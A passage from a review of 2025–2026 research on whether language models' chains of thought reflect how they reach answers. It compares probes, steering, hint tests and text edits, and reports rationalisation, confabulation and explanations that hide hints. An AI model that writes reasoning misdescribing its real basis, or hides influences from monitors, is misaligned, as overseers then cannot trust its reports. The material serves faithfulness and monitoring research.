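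The probe's direction flipped more answers than the control for every model on every task. The control's random pushes still flipped many answers, generally levelling off at around half, the rate expected from random guessing between two options. The gap was widest for Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, mainly because random pushes affected these larger models less.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, as they decided whether to call a software tool. Before the first reasoning token, a linear probe predicted the decision with an AUROC above 0.90 for both models on both benchmarks. This early prediction matched the probe's prediction at the end of the reasoning more than 80% of the time. When the models reasoned first, the strongest steering reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model,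 benchmark and direction. As a stricter control, the researchers steered with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task. This reversed no decisions, so the effect was specific to the decision.

Both teams built their directions from activations recorded before the reasoning, but they kept adding them while the model wrote. The steering may therefore have changed the final answer directly, without changing any earlier commitment. Cox and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest stopping the steering before the answer phrase. Steering only at the last token of the prompt would test the second premise more closely, because any effect on the answer would have to start from the model's state before the reasoning.

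Erasure has a similar limitation. In *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), removing the answer token's direction from a model's activations changed whether the answer was correct in up to 23% of cases for Qwen 2.5 7B on competition mathematics and up to 55% for a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on a logic task. But removing that direction might make the answer harder to produce no matter when the model settled on it.

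Cox and colleagues repeated their experiments on GPT-OSS 20B, a reasoning model. The probe predicted the model's answer with an AUROC above 0.9 only on the anachronisms task. On every task, including that one, steering flipped hardly more answers than random directions did. The researchers suggest that reasoning models compute more of the answer in the text, but they accept that their steering method may be too weak for such models.

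### What steered models write

When steering produced a wrong answer, Cox and colleagues had GPT-5-mini judge whether the reasoning contained a false premise and whether the conclusion followed from the stated premises. The counts below come from a random sample of 200 texts.

| Category | False premise? | Conclusion follows? | Texts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Confabulation | Yes | Yes | 47 |
| Non-entailment | No | No | 40 |
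| Hallucination | Yes | No | 108 |
| Sound reasoning | No | Yes | 5 |

In a typical confabulation, a model that was steered to find a sentence about Lionel Messi plausible wrote that he is a basketball player. In an example of non-entailment, Gemma 2 2B correctly restated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stand, then judged that same statement implausible. The judge must have mislabeled the five texts it classified as sound, since sound reasoning from true premises cannot reach a wrong answer. When the judge classified the 200 texts again, 81.5% kept their label.

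Cox and colleagues use the confabulations to argue that steering did not simply break the models, because a model must still be able to reason to invent a premise that supports a given conclusion. But more than half of the sampled texts had both a false premise and a conclusion that did not follow, and this share generally rose with steering strength. The argument is therefore more convincing for weak steering than for strong steering.

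They use non-entailment to answer another objection, that steering might change the text and the text might then change the answer. If the premises stay correct and only the conclusion changes, the written argument can't have led to that conclusion. This is a fair inference about those 40 texts, but it doesn't show that the early state was responsible, because the steering was still active when the model wrote its conclusion. The 47 confabulations fit the objection well. For example, once the model has written that Messi plays basketball, that false premise supports the answer that a free throw is plausible.

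Esakkiraja and colleagues found similar rationalisations. A user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool was for setting the volume. The unsteered model explained that it could not play music. The steered model reasoned that the correct action was to set the volume to 100, and did so.

### What the direction represents

Cox and colleagues doubt that a model has a direction that means "my answer is A". They think the probe detects more general concepts, such as implausibility or anachronism, which determine the answer when the model applies them to a question. To check this, they multiplied each direction by the matrix that the model uses to turn activations into token probabilities, and listed the tokens that scored highest. For anachronisms, these included "impossible", and for social acceptability, "unacceptable" and "inappropriate". Many of the other tokens were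 fragments with no obvious meaning.

The result is less dramatic if the direction represents implausibility, because steering would then change how the model assesses the sentence, and both its reasoning and its answer could follow from that assessment. Cox and colleagues still consider it reasonable to call such a concept the "pre-committed answer" when an observer could infer the answer from it. They are agnostic about whether steering edits a commitment the model had already made.

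### Whether the text is idle in an ordinary run

Steering shows that a state can change the answer, but not whether the text matters when nobody steers. The edits in the first table test this more directly and give the third premise mixed support. For 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, the ellipsis changed at most 20% of answers. But Gemma 2 9B changed 52% of its answers about sport, although the probe had predicted those answers with an AUROC of 0.956. On anachronisms, where the probes were almost perfect, altered reasoning changed between 52% and 78% of answers, depending on the model. Cox and colleagues conclude that the models form these answers early but can still revise them.

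Neither edit is conclusive, because the ellipsis may have pushed Gemma towards one letter and the altered reasoning may have been persuasive in itself. Comparing the probe's prediction with the effect of the edits on each question, with a paraphrase as a control, would be more informative than comparing task averages. If the answers that change are mostly those the probe was unsure about, the model commits early on some questions and depends on the text for others. If answers the probe predicted confidently change just as often, the model only leans towards an answer early on, and the text can change it.

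A further experiment could measure how much of the steering effect passes through the text. Suppose steering reverses 60 answers out of 100. When the experimenter gives the texts written under steering to an unsteered copy of the model, 45 answers are still reversed. Steering the model while it reads the texts it wrote without steering reverses only 10. Most of the effect would have passed through the text, as most of the professor's hint did in the planet example.

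The tool-calling results suggest that such an experiment would find that the text plays some role. On one benchmark, the strongest steering made Qwen3-4B add an unwarranted tool call in 62% of cases when the model reasoned first and in 29% when it did not. The reasoning may have strengthened the steering's effect by supplying reasons for the call, or the longer outputs may have given the steering more tokens to act on.

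Text can also matter when the answer never changes, since reasoning may consider alternatives before confirming the original guess. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025) therefore measured the probability of the final answer after each reasoning step. They also added misleading cues, such as a professor's opinion. In some models, reasoning that never mentioned the cue still raised the probability of the cued answer. In others, that answer was highly probable throughout, even when the reasoning acknowledged the cue. A probability that stays flat therefore suggests that the text had little influence, but does not show that the text was inaccurate.

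A model may form its stated reasons after it has made its decision. When *Why2Speak*'s base model named the wrong type of intervention, a probe applied before the reasoning matched the named type 26% of the time and the correct type 35%, a difference that could easily be chance. At the end of the reasoning, the probe matched the named type 40% of the time and the correct type 20%. *Why2Speak* takes this as a sign that the model constructs its stated explanation while reasoning. A version of the model trained for accuracy did not show the same shift, since its probe matched the named type 51% of the time at both points.

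### Easy and hard tasks

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, followed the answers of two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B, through their chains of thought. They used a corrected version of MMLU, where many questions require only recall, and GPQA Diamond, which usually requires several steps of reasoning. At each point in the text, they tried to predict the final answer in three ways:

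- **Attention probe.** A classifier took a weighted average of the activations at all the tokens so far, with weights it had learned in training.
- **Forced answer.** They truncated the reasoning and recorded the model's answer.
- **Monitor.** Another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the answer the model had indicated, if any.

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answer were accurate from the beginning, long before the monitor could name an answer. In 215 of 522 responses by R1, the probe's confidence was at least 90% throughout. On GPQA Diamond, all three methods started with much lower accuracy and improved gradually. For each dataset, Boppana and colleagues calculated the difference between the rates at which the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. The datasets differed less for GPT-OSS,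 at 0.435 on MMLU and 0.227 on GPQA Diamond.

They had trained the probe only on MMLU, which could have made it less accurate on GPQA Diamond, but forced answers, which need no training, showed the same pattern. It is less clear that the early text on MMLU is what they call "performative". The monitor was told not to solve the question, so it was bound to lag whenever the model knew the answer before writing anything. The gap shows that the model could have answered sooner, but it doesn't show that the text misdescribed the model's reasoning.

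Some early guesses also changed during the reasoning. R1's confidence in one answer to a question about Python was about 90% until its reasoning reached a difference between two versions of the language, and then both the text and the probe switched to another answer. Responses with constant high confidence had about half as many backtracks and similar turns per step as the others. This suggests that such turns reflect real uncertainty, although Boppana and colleagues found that they didn't consistently come before or after shifts in the probe.

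A probe that reads activations partway through the reasoning may detect the option the model is about to name rather than its final answer, a problem that Cox and colleagues' probe largely avoids. In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) trained separate probes for the next option named and for the final answer. They tested both on invented logic puzzles, using Qwen3.5-4B's activations just before the model first named a wrong option. The probe for the next option was right 97% of the time. The probe for the final answer was right 22% of the time, compared with 19% for guessing, although the model solved nearly all the puzzles.

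The same confound does not explain early decoding on MMLU. Han and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B's final answer was much easier to decode than the next option, and could be decoded before the model had mentioned any option. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct answer only 12%. The probes and positions also differed between the two experiments, so the task may not be the only reason the results differed.

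Another test, which needs no probe, is to make the model answer before it finishes reasoning. Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, did this after every sentence of reasoning. Qwen3-4B's forced answer never changed in 98% of cases when the task was to select a tool, 59% for multiple-choice questions and 19% for mathematics problems with numerical answers. The paper's headline figure, that answers change in only 32% of queries, averages over these very different tasks. Making the model answer with no reasoning lowered its accuracy by 15 percentage points on multiple choice and 60 on mathematics.

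On three harder benchmarks, early commitment did not simply fall with difficulty:

| Benchmark | Accuracy | Forced answer never changed | Reasoning tokens after the last change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 5% | 39% | 50% |
| GPQA Diamond | 56% | 36% | 46% |
| AIME 2026 (competition mathematics) | 73% | 27% | 16% |

The benchmark with by far the lowest accuracy had the most answers that never changed. A model may keep its first guess because it already knows the answer or because its reasoning makes no progress. Early commitment seems to be less common on problems that require reasoning the model can do, rather than on harder problems in general.

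Much of the text after the last change may still be unnecessary. *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026) reports that reasoning models typically move abruptly from temporary guesses to a stable answer, often within a single step, and that stopping there shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with little loss of accuracy. This supports the third premise only for the steps after that transition, because the answer was not yet settled before it. In arithmetic, the transition can come very late. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) found that the answer a model gave when asked directly usually became stably correct only near the end of the reasoning.

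Whether the answer is already fixed depends on the model as well as the task. In Boppana and colleagues' comparison of DeepSeek-R1 with smaller models trained on its outputs, the final answer on MMLU could generally be decoded earlier in larger models, probably because they can answer more of the questions without reasoning. Training also has an effect. Lewis-Lim and colleagues found that, on commonsense, analytical and science questions, models trained to imitate a stronger model's reasoning changed their initial answer 65% of the time, compared with 25% for ordinary instruction-tuned models and 24% for models trained to reason by reinforcement learning.

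## Generic tests and probes compared on the same explanations

Most studies use either generic tests or probes, each on its own models and questions. When two studies disagree, the cause may therefore be their different models or questions rather than their methods. Four studies from 2026 reduce this problem by using both generic tests and probes on the same models and, in most cases, the same explanations.

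### A score that runs backwards

*Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness* reanalyses FaithCoT-Bench, in which two specialists labelled chains of thought as faithful or unfaithful based on signs in the text. The version it uses has 1,303 fully labelled explanations, of which 633 have step-removal scores. These scores exist only for the two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

A low step-removal score means that deleting single steps hardly changes the answer's probability, which is supposed to indicate an unfaithful explanation. Against the human labels, the score's AUROC was 0.349, so reversing it would have given better results. The study then separated explanations of correct answers from those of wrong ones. The table gives AUROCs for detecting unfaithful explanations, with each detector used as intended.

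| Detector | All 633 | Correct answers | Wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whether the answer is wrong | 0.696 | – | – |
| Step-removal score | 0.349 | 0.333 | 0.470 |
| Shift in the answer from step to step | 0.374 | 0.341 | 0.519 |
| Number of unsupported steps | 0.569 | 0.626 | 0.541 |
| Number of steps | 0.575 | 0.622 | 0.547 |
| Language model as judge | 0.771 | 0.832 | 0.635 |

The top row isn't a usable detector, because it requires the correct answer. It shows how far one can get without looking at the reasoning at all. For a yes-or-no rule,

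AUROC = ½ × (1 + hit rate − false-alarm rate)

In the full set, 233 of the 340 unfaithful explanations and 281 of the 963 faithful ones accompany wrong answers. Labeling an explanation unfaithful whenever its answer is wrong therefore gives a hit rate of 0.69 and a false-alarm rate of 0.29, for an AUROC of 0.70. Apart from the judge, no detector in the table beats this rule, even when the detector's scores are reversed.

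Among wrong answers, none of the automatic scores was distinguishable from chance. The confidence interval for the reversed step-removal score reaches 0.598, so a modest effect remains possible. Another score counts unsupported steps, using a small model to check whether each step follows from the earlier ones. This count works on correct answers mostly because longer texts have more steps that can fail. The share of unsupported steps does no better than chance.

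This matters because 69% of the labelled unfaithfulness is in explanations of wrong answers. However, this figure is sensitive to the labels, which changed considerably between versions. The counts in the original FaithCoT-Bench paper by Shen and colleagues give 52%. The number of unfaithful explanations of correct answers later fell from 185 to 107, although the total number of explanations rose.

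The judge, GPT-4o-mini, saw the question and the explanation but not the correct answer. On all 1,303 explanations, including those of two closed models, it scored 0.830 for correct answers and 0.679 for wrong ones. The second figure partly reflects differences between models, since within each model the judge scored only 0.60 to 0.66. The drop was slight in algebra (from 0.905 to 0.880) and large in logic puzzles (from 0.799 to 0.624).

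### Why the score reverses

The average step-removal scores show where the reversal comes from:

| | Labelled faithful | Labelled unfaithful |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct answer | 0.230 | 0.405 |
| Wrong answer | 0.371 | 0.397 |

Faithful explanations of correct answers have the lowest average. They also strongly affect the overall AUROC, because about 47% of the pairs behind it, based on the study's counts, compare an unfaithful explanation of a wrong answer with a faithful explanation of a correct one.

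*Two Regimes* explains the pattern by saying that the score measures how tightly the answer is coupled to the reasoning. A model that has solved a problem can work out a deleted step again and keep its answer, so its explanation looks unfaithful. If the explanation is instead a rationalisation tightly tied to the answer, deleting a step changes the answer, and the explanation looks faithful. In the earlier train example, a model that doesn't know how to convert 45 minutes into hours may have reached 80 kilometres per hour through a dubious step, and it may abandon that answer when the step is deleted.

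The first half of this account is convincing, because deletion tests have the same weakness elsewhere, but the second half is less convincing. If a model's answer was fixed before it wrote anything, deleting part of the justification should not change it, and the score should be low. A high score means that the answer depended on the text. Many explanations that the annotators judged to be post-hoc may therefore come from questions on which the model was uncertain.

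Question difficulty alone could then explain the reversal. On harder questions, the model would write shakier arguments, which annotators would more often label unfaithful, and deletions would more easily change its answers. One could test this by measuring the model's confidence without any reasoning and comparing only explanations for which that confidence is similar.

On either account, the score may still measure causal dependence reasonably well. But it does not work as a substitute for the annotators' judgement, and the study warns against using it to decide whether other detectors work.

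### Whether the labels are at fault

The annotators could probably see whether an answer was correct, and a wrong answer may have made them more suspicious of the reasoning. *Two Regimes* raises this objection itself. If it is right, both the 69% and the success of the rule based on wrong answers partly reflect how people label explanations.

The study replies that its results hold with either of two labels in the data, a four-way code that combines faithfulness with correctness and a plain yes-or-no label. This is a weak defence, since the same people assigned both and the two agree in 95.7% of cases. (The benchmark's documentation also had the codes for correct and wrong answers the wrong way round until July 2026, so anyone who followed it would have swapped the two groups.)

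The study also responds that the reversal appears in cases no annotator labelled, namely the mathematics questions described earlier that a model got wrong until a user's remark suggested the correct answer. For multiple-choice questions of this kind, the step-removal score had an AUROC of 0.389 for Llama and 0.251 for Qwen. But the comparison explanations came from questions the model had solved unaided, and those answers should stay the same when steps are removed anyway. The study acknowledges that this result supports its coupling account more than it confirms a reversal with respect to faithfulness.

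A better reply is that the step-removal score is most strongly reversed in the column for correct answers, where the annotators cannot have used correctness to tell the explanations apart. Being able to see whether an answer was correct could explain where the explanations labelled unfaithful are concentrated, but it can't directly explain why the score is reversed among correct answers.

### What probes add on wrong answers

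Among the probes for wrong answers, only Llama's was distinguishable from chance, with the AUROC of about 0.67 reported earlier. Among the probes for correct answers, only Qwen's passed the permutation test. *Two Regimes* concludes that what probes can detect depends on the model. The data hardly support this, because Llama's probe for correct answers had a higher AUROC than Qwen's and failed the test with only 26 unfaithful examples.

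The most useful comparison covers 144 of Llama's explanations of wrong answers, which both the judge and a probe scored. The judge's AUROC was 0.599 and the probe's was 0.656. Their scores were almost uncorrelated (a rank correlation of 0.05), which suggests that they pick out different explanations. Averaging the two scores raised the AUROC to 0.699, and the 95% confidence interval for the gain over the judge was 0.02 to 0.19.

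The probe therefore seems to have used information that the judge missed. That information may still be in the text, since the probe's activations came from running the model over the finished explanation, and a stronger judge than GPT-4o-mini might find it. However, a classifier built on a separate language encoder did no better than chance.

There is little evidence that the signal affects the answer. Pushing strongly along the "unfaithful" direction changed 22% of 51 answers, compared with 8% for a random direction. Pushing equally strongly in the opposite direction changed 16%, compared with 20% for the random direction. The experimenters used only one random direction and describe the result as weak.

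### Training a probe on constructed cases

The annotations contain only 221 unfaithful explanations from the two open models, too few to train a good probe. *Two Regimes* therefore produced more unfaithful explanations in two ways, trained probes on them, and tested those probes on the human labels.

To produce instructed rationalisations, the experimenters gave a model the correct answer to a mathematics problem and told it to write convincing reasoning that led there. They compared these with texts the same model wrote when solving problems by itself. Before recording activations, they removed the instruction, so the activations came from only the question and the finished text. Probes separated the two kinds of text better than chance in all seven models tested, with AUROCs of 0.56 to 0.81 on new examples.

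The other training set used the hint-induced texts, in which a model adopted the suggested answer without mentioning the suggestion. The table shows how well each type of probe did on the annotated explanations. The figures are averages over all layers, so picking the best layer could not raise them.

| Training data | Llama, wrong answers | Llama, correct answers | Qwen, wrong answers | Qwen, correct answers |
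| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Instructed rationalisations | 0.431 | 0.557 | – | 0.517 |
| Hint-induced texts (mathematics) | 0.616 | 0.555 | 0.484 | 0.425 |

Only the 0.616 is statistically significant (p = 0.034 after correction for testing two models). The instructed texts were easy to detect but useless as training data for the annotated cases. This is probably because justifying a given answer on request produces a distinctive kind of text, which a probe can learn to recognise without learning anything about explanations that a model writes unprompted.

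The transfer from the hint-induced texts is harder to dismiss as an artifact. The genuine and hint-induced texts came from questions of different difficulty, but a probe trained on the questions alone scored 0.413 on Llama's wrong answers, and a text classifier scored 0.476. Many of the labels were doubtful, because the model often solved the supposedly failed questions on another attempt. When the experimenters kept only the 47 texts whose questions the model had failed twice more, the transfer score stayed close to its original value, at 0.596, but was no longer statistically significant.

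The result is still narrow. When the hint-induced texts came from logic puzzles, Llama's probe stopped transferring and Qwen's began to, at 0.553 (p = 0.046, uncorrected for the several groups tested). Oddly, the texts all end in correct answers but help only with explanations of wrong answers. The study does not identify the shared factor. It could be the coherence of the argument, which could differ between the two kinds of hint-test text and also between careful and careless mistakes.

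### Deciding whether to speak

In *Why2Speak*, Qwen3-8B reads part of a conversation among several people and decides whether an assistant should speak now or stay silent. The conversations are synthetic, and speaking is the right choice at about 13% of the decision points.

The model can decide at once or write a chain of thought first. When it decided at once, it spoke at 98.9% of the moments when it should have stayed silent and missed 2.6% of the moments when it should have spoken. When it wrote a chain of thought first, it spoke at 23.2% of the moments when it should have stayed silent, but missed 57.9% of the moments when it should have spoken.

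Linear probes applied just before the reasoning predicted the eventual decision with an AUROC of 0.664. A classifier given only the words of the prompt reached 0.631, a difference smaller than the variation between repeated splits of the data. The probes' AUROC was still between 0.64 and 0.68 a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through the reasoning, and was 0.976 at the end.

A probe that finds nothing may be too weak, so the experimenters also tested the method on a copy of the model fine-tuned to decide without reasoning. A probe on the copy's activations at the same position in the prompt predicted its decisions with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.621 from the words alone. The method can therefore detect a decision that the model has already made, at least in a model trained to make it at that position.

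The result also fits the pattern Cox and colleagues found, in which answers were hardest to decode in advance on the task where reasoning helped most. Qwen3-8B can barely do this task without reasoning, so there may be little to decode. But the result comes from three-line excerpts and doesn't extend to full conversations, where the probes found a modest early signal beyond what the words revealed. Probes trained on excerpts also performed near chance on full conversations.

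### A control for the format of the reasoning

*Why2Speak* also tested the reasoning by editing it. Cutting it off halfway and having the model decide changed 27.7% of decisions, while replacing it with neutral filler of matching length changed 40.3%. The decisions that changed after the cut may therefore not all have depended on the missing half.

Nearly all the changes went from silence to speech, which is also where the model ends up when it decides without reasoning. Disturbing the reasoning seems to push it back towards that behaviour, whatever the missing words said. To separate content from format, the study subtracts one rate from the other:

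content effect = share changed by filler − share changed by truncation = 0.403 − 0.277 = 0.126

Keeping the first half of the reasoning preserved about 13 more decisions in every 100 than filler did (p = 7 × 10⁻⁸), which is good evidence that the content of the first half matters. It doesn't show how much the second half matters, because the 27.7% combines the effect of losing the second half's content with the effect of cutting the text off. Keeping the first half and replacing only the rest with filler would come closer to measuring that.

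Halfway through the explanation, probes could decode the decision hardly better than from the prompt, so truncating there usually cut the text off before the model had written or represented a clear conclusion. The first half can still affect the decision without settling whether the assistant should speak, for instance if the model notes there that someone has made a factual mistake.

The drift towards speaking also distorts comparisons between decisions. It can reverse a decision to stay silent but not a decision to speak, so decisions to stay silent look far more dependent on the reasoning. Scores based on probabilities fail because the model was almost certain of its choice whether its reasoning was intact, corrupted or absent. Measures of each step's contribution were therefore near zero for both genuine reasoning and known post-hoc explanations.

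In a further experiment, the researchers rewarded the model for correct decisions and added a bonus when truncating the reasoning would have changed them, which was meant to make the reasoning more influential. In three training runs with the bonus, the content effect was 0.063, 0.080 and 0.110, compared with 0.126 before training. Runs without the bonus varied more, from −0.070 to 0.110. Because the bonus had no filler control, a model could earn it by depending more on the presence of a text without depending more on what the text says.

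### Probes that read the explanation

The jump to 0.976 at the end of the reasoning also needs a control. By then, the activations summarise everything the model has written, which may include a plain statement that the assistant should stay silent. The text classifier in *Why2Speak* read only the prompt, so it can't show how much of the 0.976 comes from such statements. A text classifier that read the finished reasoning could show this. If it did as well as the probe, the late jump would mark where the model writes down its conclusion, which is not necessarily where it reaches that conclusion.

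*Why2Speak* makes this argument about a different set of probes, which predict the reason for speaking, such as correcting a fact or defining a term. When the base model stated the wrong reason, these probes' predictions matched the stated reason more often at the end of the reasoning than at the start. The same was true of the copy trained with the bonus, where the match rate rose from 29% to 39%.

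In the later figures, the model's activations match its stated reason. This could mean that the model was sincere, or that the probe recovered the reason from the words the model had already written. Probing at the start rules out the second possibility, but the model may not yet have formed a reason for the probe to find. So neither position can show that the stated reason produced the decision.

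The categories are also hard to apply. Two people independently sorted 120 explanations by the reason given in each, and they agreed on only 38%. Each person agreed more often with the language model that supplied the study's labels (55% and 66%).

### A probe against a model that reads the text

Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026), in *Catching rationalization in the act*, compared probes before and after the reasoning with a language model that reads it. They used Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 4B on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Hints came as an expert's opinion, as an XML tag, or as an answer placed in the model's own mouth earlier in the conversation. They ran every question without a hint and then once for each option with a hint towards that option, and sorted the results into three groups:

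| Group | Answer without the hint | Answer with the hint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Motivated | Another option | The hinted option |
| Aligned | The hinted option | The hinted option |
| Resistant | Another option | The same as without the hint |

In the planet example, a model is motivated if it changes its answer from Jupiter to Mars when the professor suggests Mars. It is aligned if it answers Jupiter without a hint and still does when the professor suggests Jupiter. Someone who sees only the hinted run can recognise resistant cases because the answer differs from the hint, so the hard part is telling motivated cases from aligned ones.

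The reader, GPT-5 nano, received the hinted prompt, the reasoning and the answer, and estimated the probability that the answer would have been different without the hint. The probe was a nonlinear classifier that gradually learns which directions in the activations matter most. It did about as well before the reasoning began as GPT-5 nano did with the whole text. It did better than GPT-5 nano when applied after the reasoning, clearly for Qwen and Gemma and narrowly for Llama. When the early probe also had to separate motivated cases from resistant ones, its AUROC was between 0.65 and 0.82.

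This result is useful in practice because a probe could flag a case before the model writes a long justification. It is less clear what the probe detects. Motivated and aligned cases differ only in whether the model would have chosen the hinted option without the hint. A probe can therefore succeed by detecting that the hint conflicts with the answer the model favours, or just that the hint is wrong. That would tell us something about the model's knowledge, but it wouldn't show that the model had already decided to follow the hint.

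The comparison also favours the probe. Mirtaheri and Belkin trained it separately for each model, dataset and type of hint, in most cases on questions drawn from a pool of 3,200, whereas they gave GPT-5 nano, a small model, no examples. A text classifier trained on the same labels would have been a fairer comparison. Mirtaheri and Belkin also tried to leave out explanations that mentioned the hint by searching for the words "hint", "expert" and "metadata", but they didn't apply this filter to the hints the model seemed to have written itself.

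The labels in this study come from a generic test, which asks the same question with and without a hint. The probe learns to predict the test's result from a single run. It can replace the second run and use less compute, but it can't serve as an independent check on the test.

Mirtaheri and Belkin also used probes to identify which option the hint had named. For Qwen, with an expert's hint on MMLU, accuracy at one middle layer was 0.99 when the reasoning began, fell almost to the 0.25 expected from guessing, and rose to 0.95 at the end. They suggest that the model returns to the hint as it approaches its answer. The probe might instead be detecting the answer the model is about to give, although they report that accuracy stayed high even when the model didn't follow the hint. The model could still draw on the activations over the prompt when accuracy was low, so the drop doesn't mean it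 had lost the hint. They didn't test whether the information about the hint affected the answer.

### Corrupted steps beside probes

In the last of the four studies, the probes and the text edits measure plainly different things. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupted one step of a reasoning text, deleted everything after it, and measured how much the model's preference for the correct answer fell. They worked with logits, the raw scores that a model turns into probabilities. The margin is

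LD = (logit of the correct answer − highest logit of any other token) / S

where S is the typical spread of the model's logits, which makes different models comparable. Their measure is the percentage of the margin that the corruption removes:

NLDD = 100 × (LD with clean text − LD with corrupted text) / |LD with clean text|

If the margin in favor of the correct answer falls from 4 to 1 after the damage, NLDD is 75. If it rises from 4 to 6, NLDD is −50.

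In PrOntoQA, one of the tasks, the model must decide whether a statement follows from rules about invented creatures, such as "every wumpus is a zumpus". A probe was also trained to predict, from the activations at the end of each step, whether the final answer was true or false.

| Model, on PrOntoQA | Task accuracy | NLDD | Probe accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B | 100% | 84.3 | 91.7% |
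| Llama 3.1 8B | 100% | 20.6 | 91.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 99% | −52.5 | 91.7% |

(The paper's text swaps the NLDD figures for the first two models, but its tables agree on the values above.) The probes are almost equally accurate for all three models, while the effect of the corruption ranges from strongly harmful to strongly helpful. An observer therefore couldn't tell which of these models depends on its reasoning just from knowing that the answer is decodable.

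Ye and colleagues call Gemma's behaviour anti-faithful and conclude that it had computed its answer in advance. But the corrupted text is also shorter than the clean one, so the score may be negative because Gemma answers better after less text. Cutting a clean text at the same place would separate the effect of the error from that of the length. The researchers acknowledge a different ambiguity caused by the deletion. A low score may mean that the model barely relies on the corrupted step, or that the earlier steps were already enough.

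Ye and colleagues also report a striking result on a task with nested brackets, in which the model has to name the next closing bracket. Gemma got 0% right, yet a probe recovered the current nesting depth with 82% accuracy. They take this as evidence that the model represents the structure it needs but fails to use it. However, the depth is written in every reasoning step, as in "stack depth is 2", and the probe was applied to activations at the end of the step. It may therefore have recovered a number that had just appeared in the text, which is the same leak as in the late probes above. Knowing the depth also wouldn't be enough to solve the task, because the model needs to know which kind of bracket to close next, not just how many are open.

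They also report that the most influential step tends to come 70% to 85% of the way through a text, and that the steps after it could be cut. On PrOntoQA, however, influence peaked at the last of the 16 steps for both Llama and DeepSeek-Coder, so there were no later steps to cut.

### Where the two kinds of test agree and conflict

The probes and the edits agree most clearly in the study of when to speak. The probes detected almost no sign of the decision before the reasoning, and editing the reasoning showed that its content affected the decision. Each result makes the other more credible, because a weak probe could explain the first and a disturbed format could explain the second, but either one is unlikely to explain both.

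Several of the conflicts disappear once we distinguish what each method measures. The step-removal score measures whether the answer depends on single steps, while the annotators in FaithCoT-Bench judged whether the argument looks like the real basis for the answer. These can disagree because a model may rely on every step of a bad argument, or reach its answer without using a good one. On PrOntoQA, the probe tests whether the answer is present in the activations and NLDD measures whether damaging the text changes the answer, so high probe accuracy is compatible with any value of NLDD. Similarly, motivated reasoning can be detectable in advance even when the text influences the answer, as in the nudged reasoning that Macar and colleagues described.

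A conflict over causal dependence itself is harder to assess. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane, 2026) compared text edits with activation patching, which needs access to the model's activations but no trained probe. Qwen3-4B followed chains of two to six facts about invented names and wrote down the name it reached at each step. For each step, the researchers chose a replacement name that would lead to a different, known answer. In one test, they wrote the replacement into the text and let the model continue. In the other, they left the text unchanged and replaced the activations at the original name with activations from a run in which the model had written the replacement. They counted a success only if the model gave the predicted answer.

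The text edit succeeded in 88.2% of cases and patching in 76.9%. Among matched cases, 111 succeeded only with the text edit and 14 only with patching. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane conclude that text edits overstate how much answers depend on stated steps, especially in short chains, where the gap was 20 percentage points. They point out that a model may change its answer because it rereads the altered text.

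But rereading the text is one way an answer can depend on it, so the text edit correctly measures causal dependence in those cases. Patching tests only whether the activations at one layer over one name carry that name into the answer. It also misses some real effects. When the experimenters patched the underlying fact in the prompt, which should determine the answer, they succeeded only 83% of the time, so some of the 11-point gap probably comes from the limits of patching.

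On Llama's wrong answers, the judge and the probe were tested against the same human labels for the same 144 explanations, so their disagreement cannot be due to different questions. Both did somewhat better than guessing, but they ranked the explanations almost independently. Either each detects a different kind of unfaithfulness that the annotators grouped under one label, or both are too noisy for their rankings to match. Labels that separate skipped steps from post-hoc justification would help decide between these possibilities, but only with far more than 144 examples.
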